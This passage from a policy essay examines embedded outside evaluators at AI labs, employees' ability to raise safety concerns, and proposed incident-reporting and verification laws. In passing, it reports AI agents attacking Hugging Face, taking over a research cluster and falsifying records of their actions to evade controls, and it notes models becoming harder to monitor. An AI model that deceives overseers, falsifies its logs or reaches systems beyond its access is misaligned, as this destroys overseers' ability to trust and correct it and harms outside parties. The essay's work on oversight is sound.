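The study also gave outsiders evidence to challenge Anthropic. Ajeya Cotra of METR said that, from her reading of the study, Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Before October, an employee who thought so would have had to raise it internally or risk leaking it. Cotra could say it under her own name, backed by months of her colleagues' work, without any Anthropic employee having to become a whistleblower.

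### What changes for an employee

The two OpenAI employees who warned executives about weak monitoring in the spring of 2026 had three options after the executives refused. They could give up, go to a regulator that might not understand the problem, or talk to a journalist and risk dismissal. If METR had been working at OpenAI on the terms it has at Anthropic, the employees could have gone to its evaluators on site, who could have inspected the monitoring themselves and published what they found.

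The employee would not have had to prove much. A regulator usually needs documents or a suspected violation before it acts, but an evaluator who already has access to the systems may only need to be told where to look. Answering an evaluator's question is also easier than volunteering an accusation. A researcher who is asked about gaps in the monitoring can describe them as they would to a colleague.

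Standing access could also remove the need to campaign for an invitation after each incident. In July, Hugging Face, METR and several prominent researchers had to press OpenAI in public while the company was still deciding what to release. An evaluator who already has access can start the same day, before memories fade or somebody encrypts the model. This works only if the contract covers incidents. Anthropic's does, while METR's new assignment at OpenAI concerns one training run.

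Anthropic has also published the most useful rule so far on how staff may speak to evaluators. Employees can share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, except for customer data, legally privileged material and model architectures. They don't need to check whether a manager has approved each conversation.

Under its terms at OpenAI, by contrast, Apollo starts with a list of approved staff, and it needs the company's confirmation or independent proof before it can publish what an employee said. This protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes. But if an employee says a manager is hiding a problem, Apollo may need OpenAI to confirm the claim before publishing it.

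On 14 October, METR proposed that developers should go further by letting evaluators interview staff privately, publish on time and disclose any limits on their access. Private interviews would matter a great deal to people who are afraid to speak, because other safeguards help little if a manager can see who was interviewed.

### What the company still decides

Anthropic and OpenAI grant this access voluntarily, and either company can refuse to renew it. Apollo's four months of access end in spring 2027. OpenAI and Transluce plan to follow their six-week assessment with a longer one early that year. An employee who helps an assessor in December could have no assessor to talk to by the summer.

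A company can also withhold from outside evaluators the subject that worries its staff most. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic keeps model architectures off limits because evaluators may also work with other companies. Anthropic generally tries to share architectural details when the stakes justify it, after internal approval. But architecture was at the centre of the dispute at OpenAI, where Korbak and Mikita Balesni feared designs that would let models think without writing their reasoning down. An Anthropic researcher with the same fear could tell METR that the model had become harder to monitor, but might need the company's permission to explain why.

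Outside access still carries a risk of leaks. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in March and tried in May to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information, but called both episodes near misses. Anthropic tries to limit the damage from any leak by isolating the embedded team, so that even METR staff who work on other Anthropic projects cannot see the team's work.

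The employee also still risks misjudging a boundary, because even a clear rule is easy to break in conversation. Suppose an evaluator asks why a model's written reasoning has become shorter, and an engineer says the model now does more of its reasoning internally. The company could call that a description of the model's behaviour or of its architecture, and it alone decides whether to discipline the engineer. Besides writing the clear rules that the fired researchers asked for, companies could promise not to punish honest mistakes in approved conversations, which would be a small concession.

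Anthropic compares its evaluators to the government examiners who work inside large banks, and admits that the comparison is imperfect. One important difference is that American law forbids banks from punishing employees for telling a federal banking agency about a possible violation, gross mismanagement or a substantial danger to public safety. An Anthropic employee who speaks to METR has the company's permission, which it can withdraw, but usually no such legal protection.

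Bank supervision also shows that outsiders who work inside a company can become too comfortable with it. In 2012 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York dismissed Carmen Segarra, an examiner assigned to Goldman Sachs, after she refused to soften her finding that the bank lacked a proper policy on conflicts of interest. The New York Fed denied that this was the reason. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of conversations, and in the excerpts that ProPublica and *This American Life* published in 2014, some of her colleagues sounded anxious not to offend the bank. Evaluators who need an AI company's consent to return have more reason to avoid offending it than those examiners did, since the examiners had legal powers and did not need Goldman's invitation.

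Some evaluators are also paid by the companies they evaluate, which adds to the problem. METR takes no funding from AI companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*, and it announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. But Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture to evaluate it, although Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture also makes its money by helping businesses adopt AI, so a finding that frightened customers could hurt its other work.

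Embedded evaluators can do some of what employees have been trying to do, especially finding and publishing technical problems. They cannot yet replace staff pressure, because that pressure helped them get access and may be needed to keep it. Altman made his promise in the week when Coxon's warning dominated the news. By November, when attention had moved on, OpenAI offered considerably less. The alternative is to make outside scrutiny a legal duty, so that it does not depend on how much people complain.

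### Making outside scrutiny compulsory

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that Suhas Subramanyam co-sponsors, would make developers report serious incidents. Congress had not passed it by early December 2026, so it will lapse on 3 January unless both houses act. Two incidents illustrate the case for required reporting. Hugging Face knew that somebody had attacked it but had to wait five days for OpenAI to identify itself. The public learned of the later takeover of OpenAI's research cluster only because the company disclosed it.

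California already requires companies to report incidents under SB 53, but the law defines them narrowly. The Hugging Face hack killed nobody, so OpenAI's duty to report it would probably have depended on whether the agents had deceived the company to evade its controls, in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely. METR and Redwood discovered only in mid-August that some agents had falsified the records of their actions. A company with 15 days to report might not have known that the incident was reportable. A federal law would work better if it also covered unauthorised access to other people's systems, which is much easier to recognise.

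Companies can fairly object that a detailed report may teach attackers how an agent escaped. Filing reports confidentially and publishing a short summary would reduce most of that risk. The cost of reporting should be manageable for developers that spend billions of dollars on computing, but a very broad definition of a reportable incident could leave officials with too many trivial reports. California counts about 80 incidents at OpenAI alone in its lawsuit. An understaffed agency might also simply accept each company's account of an incident.

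A legal duty for companies to report incidents would help employees even if officials read few of the reports. At present, a researcher who complains that executives are hiding an incident may be objecting to a lawful decision. If the law required disclosure, the researcher could report a violation to a public authority, and section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code already protects employees who do that.

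Jerry McNerney, a Democratic state senator in California, introduced another proposal, SB 813, in 2025. The state would approve private, independent verification organisations of experts, and developers could ask one to check their safety practices. In the bill's original version, a developer that passed would have gained a defence against lawsuits over harm from its models. There are no reports that SB 813 has become law. California's two-year legislative session ended on 31 August 2026, so the bill's supporters would have to introduce a new one.

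They argue that specialists can update technical standards faster than legislators, and that protection in court would give companies a strong reason to accept those standards. But companies could decide whether to take part and which organisation to approach. The organisations would compete for their business, so a strict one might lose customers to a lenient one. Accountants faced this problem at Enron, whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned more from consulting for the company than from auditing it. Congress responded in 2002 by creating a public board to inspect auditors and banning them from selling many other services to the companies they audit. A verification scheme would need similar rules, especially because the defence in court means that a carelessly issued certificate could leave an injured person without compensation.

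Amodei's plan goes furthest, though it was a chief executive's outline and not a bill before Congress. In November 2026, in the second part of his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the leading labs. The government could block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

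The best reason for such a law is that it would bind competitors equally. At present, a company that gives evaluators generous access risks leaks and bad publicity that a rival can avoid by shutting them out. Anthropic would benefit if its rivals faced the same risks, which is partly why critics distrust the plan. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", meaning that a powerful company was shaping the rules to suit itself.

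Sacks has a point about incentives, since rules based on Anthropic's existing practice would cost Anthropic the least to follow. Compulsory evaluators could still be useful. Legislators could limit the duties to the few companies training the most powerful models, and have a public body choose the evaluators and pay them from a levy on the industry. Finding qualified, independent evaluators would be harder, because few people outside the companies can do the work, and many of them used to work at one of the companies or may want to later. Cooling-off periods between jobs would reduce the conflict of interest but leave fewer people eligible.

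A law that put evaluators in every leading lab could still fail to protect employees if the company chose which staff could meet the evaluators or learned what each person said. Legislators could guarantee private interviews, as METR has proposed, and forbid retaliation for what people say in them. California could start by adding approved evaluators to the short list of people to whom SB 53 lets employees report dangers.
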